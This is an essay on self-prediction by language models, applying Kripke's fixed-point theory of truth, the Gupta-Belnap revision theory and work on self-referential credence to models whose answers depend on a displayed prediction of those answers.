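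If an operator ends the wait by typing in "yes" or "no" as the reading, the result differs across the three stuck cases. Either answer turns out correct for the truth-teller, neither does for the liar, and only "yes" does for the tautology-teller, although nothing had settled the matter before the operator typed. The consistent value of 0.83 in the first section resembles the tautology-teller more than the prompt claim, because it is accurate only if the model is shown it.

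### Why a correct belief may be missing when the answer isn't

Real language models produce output without needing a display first, so the claim "The model will say yes" always turns out true or false, unlike the liar sentence. This holds even for a model that contradicts every prediction.

The model can also respond to a blank display, and this can break monotonicity. If the contrary model outputs "no" when its display is blank, the claim is false at stage 0 and the display shows "no" at stage 1. The model then outputs "yes", so the stage-0 value has to be retracted.

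The model may have no correct belief about its answer beforehand. The contrary model says no if it believes it will say yes, and yes if it believes it will say no. The claim "The model correctly believes beforehand that it will say yes" is therefore false, whichever belief the model has. The gap appears when someone tries to determine the model's belief by the rule "believe that you will say yes exactly if you will". No belief satisfies this rule for the contrary model, while both beliefs satisfy it for a model that follows its own prediction.

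To apply the theory here, we have to replace "is true" with something like "is correct to believe beforehand". This works under two conditions. First, whenever there is a correct belief, the model must actually hold it, because a mistaken belief can also influence the answer and the construction contains no mistaken beliefs. Second, beliefs added later must not change answers settled at earlier stages, which excludes models that respond to the absence of a belief.

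The first condition is the bigger idealisation. Kripke's theory describes truth, which leaves no room for error, but a model can be mistaken about its own next answer. The theory can therefore show which beliefs would be correct, but not which beliefs a model has. Representing a reading of 0.83 would also require a version of the theory with probabilities.

Holliday and Pacuit discuss the sentence "Ann does not believe this sentence is true." It is false if Ann believes it and true if she doesn't, in which case anyone else can correctly believe it. Under standard assumptions about Ann's beliefs, the sentence is a "blindspot" for her, meaning that she can't believe it even though it is true. If she notices that she doesn't believe it, she has a conclusive reason to believe it, but believing it would make it false. A hidden probe can be right about a contrary model for the same reason that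 other people can be right about Ann.

Caie (2011) argues in *Paradox and Belief* that certain treatments of the liar paradox lead to surprising conclusions about the beliefs of rational agents. Some philosophers in this debate locate the gap in the belief itself, proposing that it can be indeterminate whether Ann believes the sentence. This proposal is harder to apply to a probe, which returns a definite number for any activations. Any indeterminacy would have to be about whether that number measures a belief.

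Kripke considered extending his approach to belief. Richard Montague and David Kaplan had shown that treating belief as a property of sentences, as Kripke's language treats truth, is likely to produce paradoxes like the liar. Kripke suggested defining this property using the operator "the agent believes that" and the truth predicate, evaluated across possible worlds. He thought this would involve "considerable philosophical difficulties".

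Replacing belief with knowledge causes a further problem, because monotonicity fails for "safe" belief, which is belief that is also true in all the closest possible situations where the agent holds it. Adding a belief in a nearby situation where the claim is false can make a safe belief unsafe. Stern (2021) credits Kyle Banick with this observation in *Truth and Subjunctive Theories of Knowledge*. (Stern withdrew the paper because of a faulty definition in its later fixed-point proof, which doesn't affect this point.) A plain belief operator keeps the jump monotone, so it is easier to say which self-predictions a model could correctly believe than which it could know.

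The Kleene rules also fit outputs badly because they give no value to the statement that the contrary model will either say yes or not say yes. We know in advance that this statement is true, but neither of its parts has a value under the rules. Kripke allows any scheme for handling gaps as long as the jump stays monotone, and he discusses the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's scheme, supervaluation, which counts a sentence as true if it comes out true under every way of filling the gaps. The "or" statement is then true at stage 0. So is the tautology-teller claim, because the model says yes whichever word is on the display. The truth-teller and the liar still have no value.

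Supervaluation considers only complete sets of readings, so it suits a display that always shows something. It oddly allows "p or q" to be true when neither p nor q is true. This seems right for self-predictions, because an operator can be sure that the model will give one of two answers even if there is no correct prediction to show the model about which one it will give.

### Objections to Kripke's theory

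The best-known objection to Kripke's theory is that its result can't be stated in the language it describes. The liar sentence never gets a value, so it isn't true. But that is what the sentence means, so asserting it in Kripke's language would bring back the contradiction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011), the claim that the liar is neither true nor false is even equivalent, in this logic, to the claim that it is both. Kripke wrote that "the ghost of the Tarski hierarchy is still with us", and conceded that the liar's status has to be described from outside the language.

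The objection has a counterpart for displays. Suppose a display can also read "no correct prediction", and a model outputs "no" if the display reads "yes" and outputs "yes" otherwise. When the display reads "no correct prediction", the model outputs "yes", as anyone who knows the rule could have predicted. But if the operator changes the display to "yes", the model outputs "no".

Kripke's reply is to "close off" the truth predicate once the construction has finished, by making "true" false of every sentence that isn't on the list E. We can then assert "The liar is not true", but p and "p is true" are equivalent only for sentences that had a truth value before the closing off. The liar is now true by ordinary standards, although the word "true" in its own language doesn't apply to it. Kripke thought that the real notion of truth for the closed-off language therefore belongs to a further language.

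Other philosophers disagree about whether anything needs repair. Vann McGee, Terence Parsons and Scott Soames have in effect held that the liar's failure to be true is a further fact that a truth predicate doesn't need to express. Hartry Field adds an unlimited series of "determinately" operators to describe the liar's status. One operator wouldn't be enough, because it would allow a new liar sentence, "This sentence is not determinately true".

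Contextualists think the same words can fail in one context and succeed in another. *Pointers to Truth* (Gaifman, 1992) opens with an example. Jack says, "What I am saying at this very moment is nonsense", and Jill replies, "Yes, what you have just said is nonsense." Jack seems to have spoken nonsense, and Jill seems to be right to say so. An observer who writes "no correct prediction can go on that display" in a private notebook is in Jill's position.

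The objection is serious for a theory of English, which seems to have only one word "true". It is less serious for a theory of self-prediction, which involves two properties anyway, coming true and having been correct to believe beforehand. Closing off the predicate produces claims that have the first property without the second.

A second objection concerns conditionals. In strong Kleene logic, "if p then q" is equivalent to "not p or q", so even "if p then p" has no value when p has none. The logician Solomon Feferman complained that in such logics "no sustained ordinary reasoning can be carried on". The objection applies here because a feedback function consists of conditionals. "If the display reads yes, the model will say no" is a fact about the contrary model, and an operator can check it with a single run. But it has no value in the least fixed point, because neither of its parts has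 one.

Adding a stronger conditional is difficult. Suppose "if p then q" were true whenever p had no value. It could then turn false once p became true and q false, so the jump would no longer be monotone. A deeper obstacle is Curry's paradox, which uses the sentence "If this sentence is true, then 1 = 0". Suppose the sentence is true. Then the conditional holds and its "if" part is true, so 1 = 0. This shows that if the sentence is true, then 1 = 0. But that is the sentence itself, so the sentence is true, and therefore 1 = 0.

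Stern (2024), in *Adequate conditionals and Kripke's theory of truth*, describes the resulting choice. If we keep the standard structural rules of logic, we must give up either the free exchange of p and "p is true" or the rule that lets us assert "if p then q" after deriving q from p. Most philosophers who have proposed new conditionals, including Field, give up the rule. Stern keeps it and restricts the exchange. His conditional is true if q is true under every admissible way of adding values that makes p true. An operator does something similar when running the model with "yes" on the display to see what follows, so Stern's conditional seems the better choice for reasoning about self-predictions.

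The last objection is that the least fixed point omits claims that are circular but harmless, such as the tautology-teller. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Revision Theory of Truth* (1995) describes three interlinked sentences that informal reasoning settles completely, while most three-valued theories leave all three without a value. Defenders of the rival revision theory say one of its advantages is that truth behaves classically when there is no vicious self-reference. *Comparing Fixed-Point and Revision Theories of Truth* provides results for a companion paper that criticises this argument.

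Supervaluation recovers some harmless claims, including the tautology-teller. Another reply is to choose a larger fixed point. In *How to Conquer the Liar*, Čulina argues for taking the largest intrinsic fixed point and then closing it off. Kripke found this fixed point especially interesting but declined to recommend any particular one.

The least fixed point contains the verdicts that hold before anyone shows the model anything. The largest intrinsic fixed point adds verdicts that become correct when shown, as long as no conflicting verdict would also have become correct if shown. An operator could therefore display "yes" for the tautology-teller without influencing which verdict is correct.

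## Revising a claim step by step: stable and unstable values

Kripke's construction starts without any truth values and never retracts one it has assigned. In 1982, Hans Herzberger and Anil Gupta independently published a theory that instead starts with a complete guess about which sentences are true and can change that guess at every step. In a 1993 book, Gupta and Nuel Belnap extended this "revision theory" to circular definitions in general.

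An operator can do the same with a language model at temperature zero. The operator sets a display to "yes", runs the model, puts its answer on the display and runs it again from the start. With the contrary model, the display alternates between "yes" and "no" for as long as the operator continues. The answers don't contradict each other, because they come from different runs. The revision theory treats reasoning about the liar in a similar way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory models this reasoning instead of blocking it. Each conclusion about the liar is only the next hypothesis, so nobody has to accept two opposite conclusions at once.

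### Hypotheses and the revision rule

A hypothesis h counts every sentence as either true or false, with no gaps. To revise it, we let the word "true" apply to exactly the sentences that h counts as true, and then evaluate every sentence by ordinary two-valued logic. The results are the next hypothesis. The function τ that takes each hypothesis to the next one is the revision rule, and repeating it gives a revision sequence:

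$$h_0, \quad h_1 = \tau(h_0), \quad h_2 = \tau(h_1), \quad \ldots$$

The encyclopedia works through an example with four sentences:

- A: "B is true or C is true"
- B: "A is true"
- C: "A is not true"
- X: "X is not true" (the liar)

Suppose the initial hypothesis counts only B as true.

| Sentence | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | false | true | true | true | true |
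| B | true | false | true | true | true |
| C | false | true | false | false | false |
| X | false | true | false | true | false |

We calculate each column from the one before it. At stage 1, A is true because B counts as true at stage 0. B is false and C is true because A counts as false at stage 0, and X is true because it counts as false at stage 0. From stage 2 on, A, B and C keep their values while X alternates.

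A, B and C settle on the same values from any start. B and C are opposites, so exactly one of them is true from stage 1 on. That makes A true from stage 2 on, which makes B true and C false from stage 3 on. X alternates between true and false from every start.

A sentence is stably true in a revision sequence if it is true at every stage from some point on. It is categorically true if it is stably true in every revision sequence, whatever the initial hypothesis. "Stably false" and "categorically false" are defined in the same way. In the example, A and B are categorically true, C is categorically false, and X isn't stable in any sequence. The truth-teller is stable in every sequence but keeps whatever value it starts with, so it is neither categorically true nor categorically false.

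A single yes-or-no display has only four possible revision rules. Under two of them, the model outputs the same answer, always yes or always no, whatever the display shows, and one revision makes the display right. Under the third, the model repeats the displayed value, so both values are stable. Under the fourth, it outputs the opposite of the displayed value, so neither value is stable.

The prompt claim and the tautology-teller from the previous section have the same revision rule, since the model's answer is yes in both cases whichever word is on the display. Kripke's stages can distinguish the two because the stages start with blank displays, which revision sequences don't contain. Revision sequences can therefore identify which readings stay correct once displayed, but not whether the facts determined the answer before a reading was displayed.

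### What three-valued theories do with A, B and C

We can also settle A, B and C informally. Either A is true or it isn't, so either B or C is true. That is what A claims, so A is true, which makes B true and C false.

Kripke's least fixed point with the Kleene rules contains none of these verdicts. A can get a value only after B or C has one, and B and C only after A has one. All three start without a value, so they never get one. The informal argument begins with "A is true or it isn't", which has no value under the Kleene rules while A has none.

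The encyclopedia concludes that the revision theory arguably captures the informal reasoning better than most three-valued theories do. Kremer and Rivello (2023) add in *Notes to The Revision Theory of Truth* that proving the claim about three-valued theories would require going through the various ways of implementing them.

Some three-valued theories settle A, B and C. If A were false, B would be false and C true, which would make A true. The only consistent assignment of truth values is therefore the one that revision reaches, and the largest intrinsic fixed point contains it. A strict form of supervaluation settles the three sentences even in its least fixed point. It considers only ways of filling the gaps that make either a sentence or its negation true, but never both. Since C is the negation of B, one of the two is true however the gaps are filled, so A is true at the first stage.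 The example is therefore evidence against combining the Kleene rules with the least fixed point, but not against three-valued theories in general.

Gupta and Belnap also object that the facts should determine how "true" applies. Kripke's fixed points differ in how they classify the truth-teller, and if all of them are acceptable, the facts haven't determined which one is correct. Some interpreters reply that only one fixed point is correct. According to Kremer and Rivello, the philosopher Michael Kremer argued that this reply conflicts with the conception of truth behind the fixed points, and Kripke endorsed Michael Kremer's understanding of the theory in correspondence.

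Gupta and Belnap hold that the facts determine the revision rule, and that this rule is what "true" contributes to a sentence. Aladdin Yaqūb, who also uses revision sequences, objects that a sequence needs an initial hypothesis to begin, which the facts don't supply, so the facts alone don't determine what is true.

I think both sides describe something real about self-predictions. Facts about the model determine the feedback function f, but they don't always determine a single reading. Which reading comes true can depend on the value the operator starts from.

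The revision theory also handles conditionals more easily. "If the display reads yes, the model will say no" has no value for the contrary model in the Kleene least fixed point, but it is true on every hypothesis. Biconditionals are harder. Each revision reverses the value of X, so "X is true if and only if X" is false on every hypothesis. Gupta and Belnap therefore read this "if and only if" as a definition, a rule for getting from one hypothesis to the next. Standefer (2013), in *Truth, Semantic Closure, and Conditionals*, argues that an adequate theory has to make such principles valid, and adds a pair of new conditionals to the revision theory to do this.

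### Repeating the feedback function

Revision works for numerical readings too. An operator shows the model a reading r, measures how often it says yes over many runs, and shows it that frequency next. If the measurements are exact, the readings follow the rule

$$r_{n+1} = f(r_n)$$

The functions below each have exactly one consistent value, but revision doesn't always reach it.

| Feedback function | Consistent value | Successive readings |
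|---|---|---|
| f(r) = 0.5 + 0.4r | about 0.83 | 0.7, 0.78, 0.812, 0.825, … |
| f(r) = 0.9 − 0.8r | 0.5 | 1, 0.1, 0.82, 0.244, 0.705, … |
| f(r) = 1 − r | 0.5 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.7, 0.3, … |
| f(r) = 1/(1 + exp(8(r − 0.5))) | 0.5 | 0.51, 0.48, 0.54, 0.42, 0.65, 0.23, 0.90, 0.04, 0.98, 0.02, … |

With 0.5 + 0.4r, the readings climb towards 0.83. With 0.9 − 0.8r, they jump from one side of 0.5 to the other but get closer to it each time. With 1 − r, they alternate between two values forever unless the operator starts at 0.5.

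In the last function, the model's probability of outputting yes falls steeply but continuously as the displayed value rises. It is close to 1 when the display is near 0, and close to 0 when the display is near 1. At a display of 0.5 the probability is also 0.5, so that display is correct. But if an operator starts at 0.51, each revision moves the display further from 0.5, and it ends up alternating between about 0.98 and 0.02.

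The slope of f at the consistent value explains the difference. Let r* be the consistent value and let eₙ = rₙ − r* be the error after n revisions. Since f(r*) = r*, the next error is

$$e_{n+1} = f(r^* + e_n) - f(r^*) \approx f'(r^*)\, e_n$$

Each revision multiplies a small error by roughly the slope f′(r*). If the slope is between −1 and 1, the error shrinks and readings that start close enough converge on r*. If the slope is above 1 or below −1, the error grows. At exactly 1 or −1, the slope alone doesn't determine whether the error shrinks or grows. If the slope is negative, the readings alternate between above and below r*.

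The slope of 0.9 − 0.8r is −0.8 everywhere. A starting value of 1 has an error of 0.5, which falls below 0.01 after 18 revisions. The last function in the table has a slope of −8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = −2 at 0.5, so a small error roughly doubles with each revision.

This condition applies only when the operator starts near r*. If the slope stays between −k and k for some k below 1 over the whole range from 0 to 1, each revision reduces the error to at most k times its previous size, so the operator can start anywhere in that range and still approach r*. There can then be only one consistent value. If there were two, a revision would have to bring them closer together, but revision leaves consistent values unchanged.

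An operator can often reach a consistent value that plain revision misses by moving the display only part of the way:

$$r_{n+1} = r_n + a\,(f(r_n) - r_n), \qquad 0 < a < 1$$

This rule has the same consistent values, but each step now multiplies the error by about 1 − a + a f′(r*). With a = 0.5 and a slope of −2, the factor is −0.5. For the smoothly contrary model, starting at 0.7 gives 0.43, 0.53, 0.48 and 0.51, and the values converge on 0.5.

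Smaller steps don't help when no consistent value exists. For the model from the second section that contradicts its display 80% of the time, plain revision makes the display alternate between 0.2 and 0.8. With half-steps, it ends up alternating between 0.4 and 0.6, and both readings are still wrong. Alternation alone doesn't show that no correct reading exists, because the operator may only be correcting too far.

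Smaller steps also fail when the slope is above 1. Suppose the model follows the display instead of opposing it, with f(r) = 1/(1 + exp(−8(r − 0.5))). The reading 0.5 is still consistent, but the slope there is now 2. Readings that start at 0.51 rise to about 0.98, and readings that start at 0.49 fall to about 0.02. Both end points are consistent, so the operator gets an accurate display either way, but the 0.02 difference in starting value determines what the model will usually say.

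### Why finite systems settle or cycle

A system of n yes-or-no claims has 2ⁿ possible hypotheses, so at least two of its first 2ⁿ + 1 stages must be identical. If the revision rule is deterministic and depends only on the current hypothesis, the same stages follow both, and the sequence repeats from then on. Every claim therefore either settles on one value or keeps repeating a fixed cycle of values.

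There are 16 possible hypotheses about the four sentences A, B, C and X. Every revision sequence ends in the same cycle of two hypotheses, which differ only on X. In revision theory, a hypothesis is "reflexive" if it returns after finitely many revisions. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Truth, Meaning, Experience* describes how we can reach definite verdicts about a circular concept by asking what is true whichever reflexive hypothesis we choose. In a finite system, these verdicts are exactly the categorical ones, because every sequence ends in a cycle of reflexive hypotheses. An operator could in principle find them by trying every hypothesis, but 20 displays already have more than a million hypotheses.

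The same argument applies to a numerical display with finitely many digits, but rounding can change the result. With two decimal places and f(r) = 0.9 − 0.8r, starting at 1 no longer leads to 0.50. The display ends up alternating between 0.52 and 0.48, because f(0.52) = 0.484 rounds to 0.48 and f(0.48) = 0.516 rounds to 0.52. The argument fails if the answers are sampled randomly, because the same display can then lead to different answers on different runs.

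### Stages after infinitely many revisions

There are finitely many real displays, so an operator needs only finitely many stages. Logicians need stages beyond the finite ones for the same reason as in Kripke's construction. In the infinite series that begins with "Snow is white", each sentence becomes stably true at some finite stage, but the claim that all of them are true can stay false at every finite stage.

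The revision theory adds a stage ω after all the finite ones. A sentence that was stable before ω keeps its value there, so every sentence in the series is true at ω, and the general claim becomes true at stage ω + 1. The process then continues to further "limit stages", which, like ω, have no stage immediately before them.

The liar has no stable value before a limit stage. Herzberger's rule counts every unstable sentence as false there, while Gupta's original rule restores the sentence's initial value. Gupta and Belnap's later rule allows either value and considers all the resulting sequences. Stern compares Herzberger's rule with one that counts a sentence as true at a limit unless it has become stably untrue. Both the liar and its negation count as true at the limit under this alternative, but neither does under Herzberger's rule.

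These choices can create patterns that have nothing to do with the sentences. Yaqūb's example is a pair of unrelated liar sentences. If they start with the same value and get the same value at every limit, they always agree, so "one is true if and only if the other is" is stably true. Yaqūb calls this an artifact and proposes a rule that makes the values at one limit depend on those at others. Herzberger's rule is especially vulnerable because it makes both liars false at ω even if they had always disagreed before. Gupta and Belnap's rule still allows sequences in which the liars agree, but it also allows sequences in which they disagree, so the agreement isn't categorical.

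Another problem is that, at a limit stage, Gupta and Belnap's rule can count both the liar and its negation as true. This violates the law that the negation of a sentence is true exactly when the sentence is not. The next revision corrects the violation, but it can recur at every later limit, so the law isn't stably true.

Gupta and Belnap therefore define a weaker notion. A sentence is nearly stably true if, from some point on, it is false at only finitely many stages between each limit and the next, counting the first limit itself. Their system T* accepts the sentences that are stably true in every revision sequence, and T# accepts those that are nearly stably true in every sequence. Unlike T*, T# accepts the negation law and similar laws for "and" and "or".

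But T# also has a strange result. Consider an infinite list of sentences. L₀ is "Some sentence on this list is not true", L₁ is "L₀ is true", L₂ is "L₁ is true", and so on. If all of them start out false, L₀ becomes true at stage 1, L₁ at stage 2 and L₂ at stage 3, so at ω the whole list is true. That makes L₀ false at ω + 1. At ω + 2, L₀ is true again but L₁ is false. At each later stage, the next sentence on the list is the only false one, until the next limit, when every sentence is true again.

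Every sentence on the list is nearly stably true but not stably true. T# therefore contains the claims that L₀ is true, that L₁ is true, and so on, but it also contains L₀, which means that some sentence on the list is not true. No finite set of these claims is contradictory, but they can't all hold of the actual list. Logicians call this ω-inconsistency. Vann McGee proved that theories in classical logic can't avoid it if they keep a full set of such laws and allow us to assert a sentence exactly when we can assert that it is true.

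Gupta and Belnap (1993) didn't choose between T* and T#. Gupta has since defended accepting ω-inconsistency, because he thinks truth needs all of these laws to serve its function in the language. In *The Concept of Truth* (2026), he argues for a particular logic of truth based on the functions the concept serves in everyday thinking, and uses this logic to criticise deflationism, the view that truth has only a logical role.

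One objection to T#, though, is that its verdicts about the list cannot all be right together, even though each can be right on its own. A compromise is to ignore only a fixed number of stages after each limit. If we ignore the limit and the two stages after it, the negation law still holds, but only L₀ and L₁ on the list pass the test, and they don't conflict with the claim that some sentence on the list is not true.

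One advantage claimed for revision theory is that truth behaves classically when a language contains no vicious self-reference. According to the encyclopedia, Philip Kremer argues that T* has this property and T# doesn't, which is another point in T*'s favour. A variant of supervaluation also has the property, so it doesn't favour revision theories over three-valued ones.

Both systems are also much harder to apply than the small examples suggest. Welch (2003), in *On revision operators*, determined how complex the set of categorical truths is when the language includes arithmetic and the limit rule allows any value for unstable sentences. The set is too complex for any computer program to list. This is a serious problem for a general theory of truth, but not for a finite set of displays, which can always be searched exhaustively.

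Numerical readings need a different limit rule. With f(r) = 0.9 − 0.8r and a start at 1, the readings approach 0.5 but never reach it. The reading never becomes stable, so the usual rule would allow any value at ω. Campbell-Moore (2019), in *Limits in the Revision Theory*, argues that a limit stage should preserve more than stable values. For example, if the readings stay at or above 0.25 from some point on, the reading at the limit should also be at least 0.25.

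The rule can't preserve every property, because readings that are always below 1 may converge to 1. Campbell-Moore therefore restricts it to "closed" properties, which carry over from a converging sequence to its limit. In its strongest form, the rule preserves all closed properties, and the permitted limit values are those that the readings keep coming arbitrarily close to. For sentences about truth, it also prevents the liar and its negation from both counting as true at a limit stage, so the negation law holds even when no stages are ignored.

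For 0.9 − 0.8r, the only permitted limit is 0.5. For 1 − r starting at 0.7, the limit must be 0.7 or 0.3. For the smoothly contrary model starting at 0.51, it must be one of the two values near 0.98 and 0.02. In the last two cases, the claim cannot reach the consistent value of 0.5, even after infinitely many revisions.

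## Degrees of belief that affect their own truth

*Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore 2016) adapts an example from the philosopher Hilary Greaves. Alice hopes for a promotion, but her insecure boss only promotes people who seem to lack confidence, and she can't fake that. In Greaves's version, if Alice's credence that she will be promoted is x, her chance of promotion is 1 − x, so a credence of 1/2 is correct. In Campbell-Moore's version, the boss will promote her if her credence is below 1/2, but not if it is 1/2 or more. The feedback function therefore drops from 1 to 0 at 1/2, as it does for the contrary model, and no credence is correct. Alice's own credence affects the outcome, so nobody has to show her a prediction.

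In *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, Bowen (2021) describes a case where James has to jump across a chasm and his chance of succeeding equals his credence that he will. Every credence matches his chance, but only 0 and 1 match the outcome. Bowen notes that we could defend any credence, only 0 and 1, or only 1 because it gets James across.

### The sentence π

Philosophers usually turn Alice's case into a sentence about its own probability:

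> π: The probability of π is not at least 1/2.

"Probability" here means an agent's credence. To construct π formally, logicians give every sentence a code number, so that arithmetic can express claims about sentences. The diagonal lemma then guarantees that some sentence π is provably equivalent to "The probability of π is not at least 1/2".

Self-referential sentences about credence are no easier to ban by their wording than liar sentences. *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2015) gives the example of a candidate, Smith, who says he has little confidence in anything the next prime minister says that day. If Smith wins the election, his remark is partly about his own credence in that remark.

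### Why an agent can't be both coherent and certain of its credences

Two principles together lead to a contradiction:

- **Coherence:** the agent's credences obey the probability axioms. The agent has the same credence in provably equivalent sentences, and if it has credence 1 in a sentence, it has credence 0 in the sentence's negation.
- **Introspection:** the agent is certain of its own credences. If its credence in a sentence is at least 1/2, it has credence 1 that this is so. If its credence is below 1/2, it has credence 1 in that.

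Let c be the agent's credence function, and let H be the sentence "My credence in π is at least 1/2". Then π is equivalent to not-H. The agent's credence in π is either at least 1/2 or below it:

$$c(\pi) \ge \tfrac12 \;\Rightarrow\; c(H) = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; c(\neg H) = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; c(\pi) = 0$$

$$c(\pi) < \tfrac12 \;\Rightarrow\; c(\neg H) = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; c(\pi) = 1$$

In each line, the first step uses Introspection and the others use Coherence. Both lines end with a credence that contradicts the starting assumption, so no credence in π satisfies both principles.

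The agent doesn't have to be fully certain for this to happen. According to Schechter's *A Liar-Like Paradox for Rational Reflection Principles*, the philosopher Michael Caie's version assumes only that the agent is more than 50% confident of the truth about H. A coherent agent has to give up enough self-knowledge that it is never more than 50% confident of that truth. For example, if its credence in π is 0.3, H is false, but the agent is only 30% confident that H is false. If its credence is 0.8, H is true, but it is only 20% confident that H is true.

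One response is to reject Introspection. *Reflection, Introspection, and Book* (Zollman and Dorst, 2024) describes a debate in which critics call Introspection an implausible assumption about agents. It is even less plausible for language models, whose self-reports can miss information that a probe can easily detect. But rejecting Introspection doesn't determine which credence Alice should have.

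Andy Egan and Adam Elga propose that Alice shouldn't believe what she has heard about her boss, because a rational agent never believes that its own opinions on a subject are reliably wrong. Campbell-Moore replies that this doesn't help with π, since the equivalence between π and not-H is a theorem of arithmetic. The proposal does fit a contrary language model that doesn't know it is contrary. Such a model can coherently be 90% confident that it will say yes and certain that it has this credence, even though it is wrong about its answer.

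### Axioms for probabilities of probabilities

In *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*, Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2022) looked for basic laws of credence that also cover sentences about credence ("typefree" means without a hierarchy of levels like Tarski's). Their simpler system keeps the usual axioms, such as that probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and that the probability of not-A is 1 minus the probability of A. A sentence of pure arithmetic has probability 1 if and only if it is true. Another rule gives probability 1 to anything provable in the system.

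The system becomes inconsistent if we add even the weak introspection axiom "If A has probability 1, then it has probability 1 that A has probability 1". The proof uses the sentence λ, "λ does not have probability 1":

1. Suppose λ has probability 1. By the new axiom, the agent is certain that λ has probability 1.
2. The agent is also certain that λ is false if it has probability 1, because this is provable. So the agent is certain that λ is false, and λ has probability 0.
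3. This contradicts the supposition, so λ doesn't have probability 1.
4. That is what λ means, so we have proved λ. By the rule for provable sentences, λ has probability 1, which contradicts step 3.

Cieśliński and colleagues point out that this doesn't rule out an agent that happens to satisfy the principle. The contradiction arises when the principle is an axiom, because the agent then must be certain of everything that follows from it. They also show that we can consistently add the converse, "If it has probability 1 that A has probability 1, then A has probability 1".

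### Caie's case for incoherent credences

In 2013, Caie argued that we should give up Coherence instead. His argument, as Campbell-Moore presents it, starts from a common defence of Coherence that James Joyce proposed in 1998. The defence assumes that credences should be as accurate as possible. A standard measure of inaccuracy is the Brier score, the average squared distance between the credences and the truth values, with 1 for true and 0 for false. If Alice has credence a in π and credence b in not-π, her inaccuracy is

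$$\tfrac12\left[(1-a)^2 + b^2\right] \text{ if } \pi \text{ is true}, \qquad \tfrac12\left[a^2 + (1-b)^2\right] \text{ if } \pi \text{ is false}$$

For any incoherent pair of credences, some coherent pair is more accurate whether π is true or false. For instance, the coherent pair (0.25, 0.75) is more accurate than the incoherent pair (0.5, 1) in both cases.

| Credences in π and not-π | Inaccuracy if π is true | Inaccuracy if π is false | Inaccuracy if Alice adopts them |
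|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 1 | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 0.5625 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Caie objects that Alice can't switch from the first pair to the second without changing the truth value of π. When her credence in π is 0.5, π is false. If she lowers her credence to 0.25, π becomes true and her inaccuracy rises from 0.125 to 0.5625. He concludes that only the last column should count, since it gives the inaccuracy she would have if she adopted the credences.

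By this criterion, the best pair is (0.5, 1). If a is at least 1/2, π is false, and the inaccuracy is lowest at a = 0.5 and b = 1, where it is 0.125. If a is below 1/2, π is true, and the inaccuracy is always above 0.125. The best coherent pair is (0.5, 0.5), which is twice as inaccurate. So Alice should be certain, correctly, that π is false while still having a credence of 0.5 that it is true. This satisfies Introspection, because not-π is equivalent to H and H is true.

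### Campbell-Moore's objections

Campbell-Moore applies Caie's criterion to other sentences and finds results that are harder to accept.

The criterion can also conflict with Introspection. An example is the sentence "My credence in this sentence is at most 1/2". The best credence is 1/2, with a squared error of 0.25. The sentence is then true, but the agent is only 50% confident in it, even though it is about the agent's own credence. So giving up Coherence doesn't always let an agent satisfy both the criterion and Introspection.

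The best credence may be negative. Suppose a sentence is true exactly if the agent's credence in it is above −1/4 and below 1/2. A credence in that range has a squared error above 1/4, and a credence of 1/2 or more has an error of at least 1/4. At −1/4 the sentence is false and the error is only 1/16. We can require credences to lie between 0 and 1, but Caie's criterion gives no reason to.

Benja Fallenstein noticed that the criterion can also require different credences in trivially equivalent sentences. If we score π together with "π and 1 = 1", the best credences are 0.5 in π and 0 in the second sentence. Alice's credence in π must be at least 0.5 to make both sentences false, and once they are false, the best credence in the second is 0.

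The result also depends on how we measure inaccuracy. Campbell-Moore constructs a sentence for which the Brier score favours a credence of 0.6 in the sentence and 0.2 in its negation, whereas the average absolute distance from the truth favours 0.5 and 0. In Joyce's original argument, a wide class of measures supports the same requirement, Coherence.

These results are compatible with Caie's calculation. If someone could give Alice any credences and wanted them to be accurate afterwards, (0.5, 1) would be the right choice by the Brier score. The disagreement is about whether accuracy of this kind makes a belief rational. Jason Konek and Ben Levinstein argue that credences should fit the world, and that accuracy doesn't count in a belief's favor when it results from the belief changing the world. In another of Greaves's examples, a woman can see a child in front of her, but she could make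 her beliefs about several other children more accurate by believing that this one isn't there. Doing so seems irrational, which supports Konek and Levinstein.

Following them, Campbell-Moore proposes that an agent should judge possible credences by the world that its *current* credences bring about. Suppose Alice has a credence of 1/3 in π. Then π is true, so a credence of 1 looks best. Once she adopts it, π is false, so 0 looks best. Adopting 0 makes π true again. Her credences go 1/3, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, as in a revision sequence for the contrary model. No single number is stable, so we can either accept the endless revision or allow Alice a credence that isn't a single number.

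### A revision theory of probability

The first option is Campbell-Moore's revision theory of probability, which revises the probability of every sentence in stages and keeps classical logic and ordinary probabilities at every stage. However, there is no good reason to treat any one stage as the correct one. If Alice knows every other relevant fact, her credence in π keeps alternating between 0 and 1 from one stage to the next.

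Another version, which extends work by Hannes Leitgeb, sets a sentence's probability to the share of stages so far at which it was true. If π starts out false, its probability goes

$$0,\ \tfrac12,\ \tfrac13,\ \tfrac12,\ \tfrac25,\ \tfrac12,\ \tfrac37,\ \ldots$$

and approaches 1/2. This is accurate as a frequency, since π is true at about half the stages. But if Alice adopts 1/2 as her credence, π is false. Campbell-Moore accordingly treats this number as a measure of how a sentence behaves under revision, separate from anyone's degree of belief.

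Leitgeb's construction, which stops at the first limit stage, also has a problem that resembles the ω-inconsistency of T#. According to Campbell-Moore, there is a property for which the construction assigns probability 1 to "Some number has it" but probability 0 to "One of the numbers up to n has it" for every n.

### Intervals and sets of probabilities

Campbell-Moore's Kripke-style theory gives some sentences a range of probabilities. It represents an agent's uncertainty as a set of possible worlds with weights that add up to 1, and applies Kripke's construction in all of them in parallel. At each stage, the lower probability of a sentence is the total weight of the worlds where it is true, and the upper probability is 1 minus the total weight of the worlds where it is false. A sentence keeps any truth value it receives in a world, so the range can only narrow from one stage to the next.

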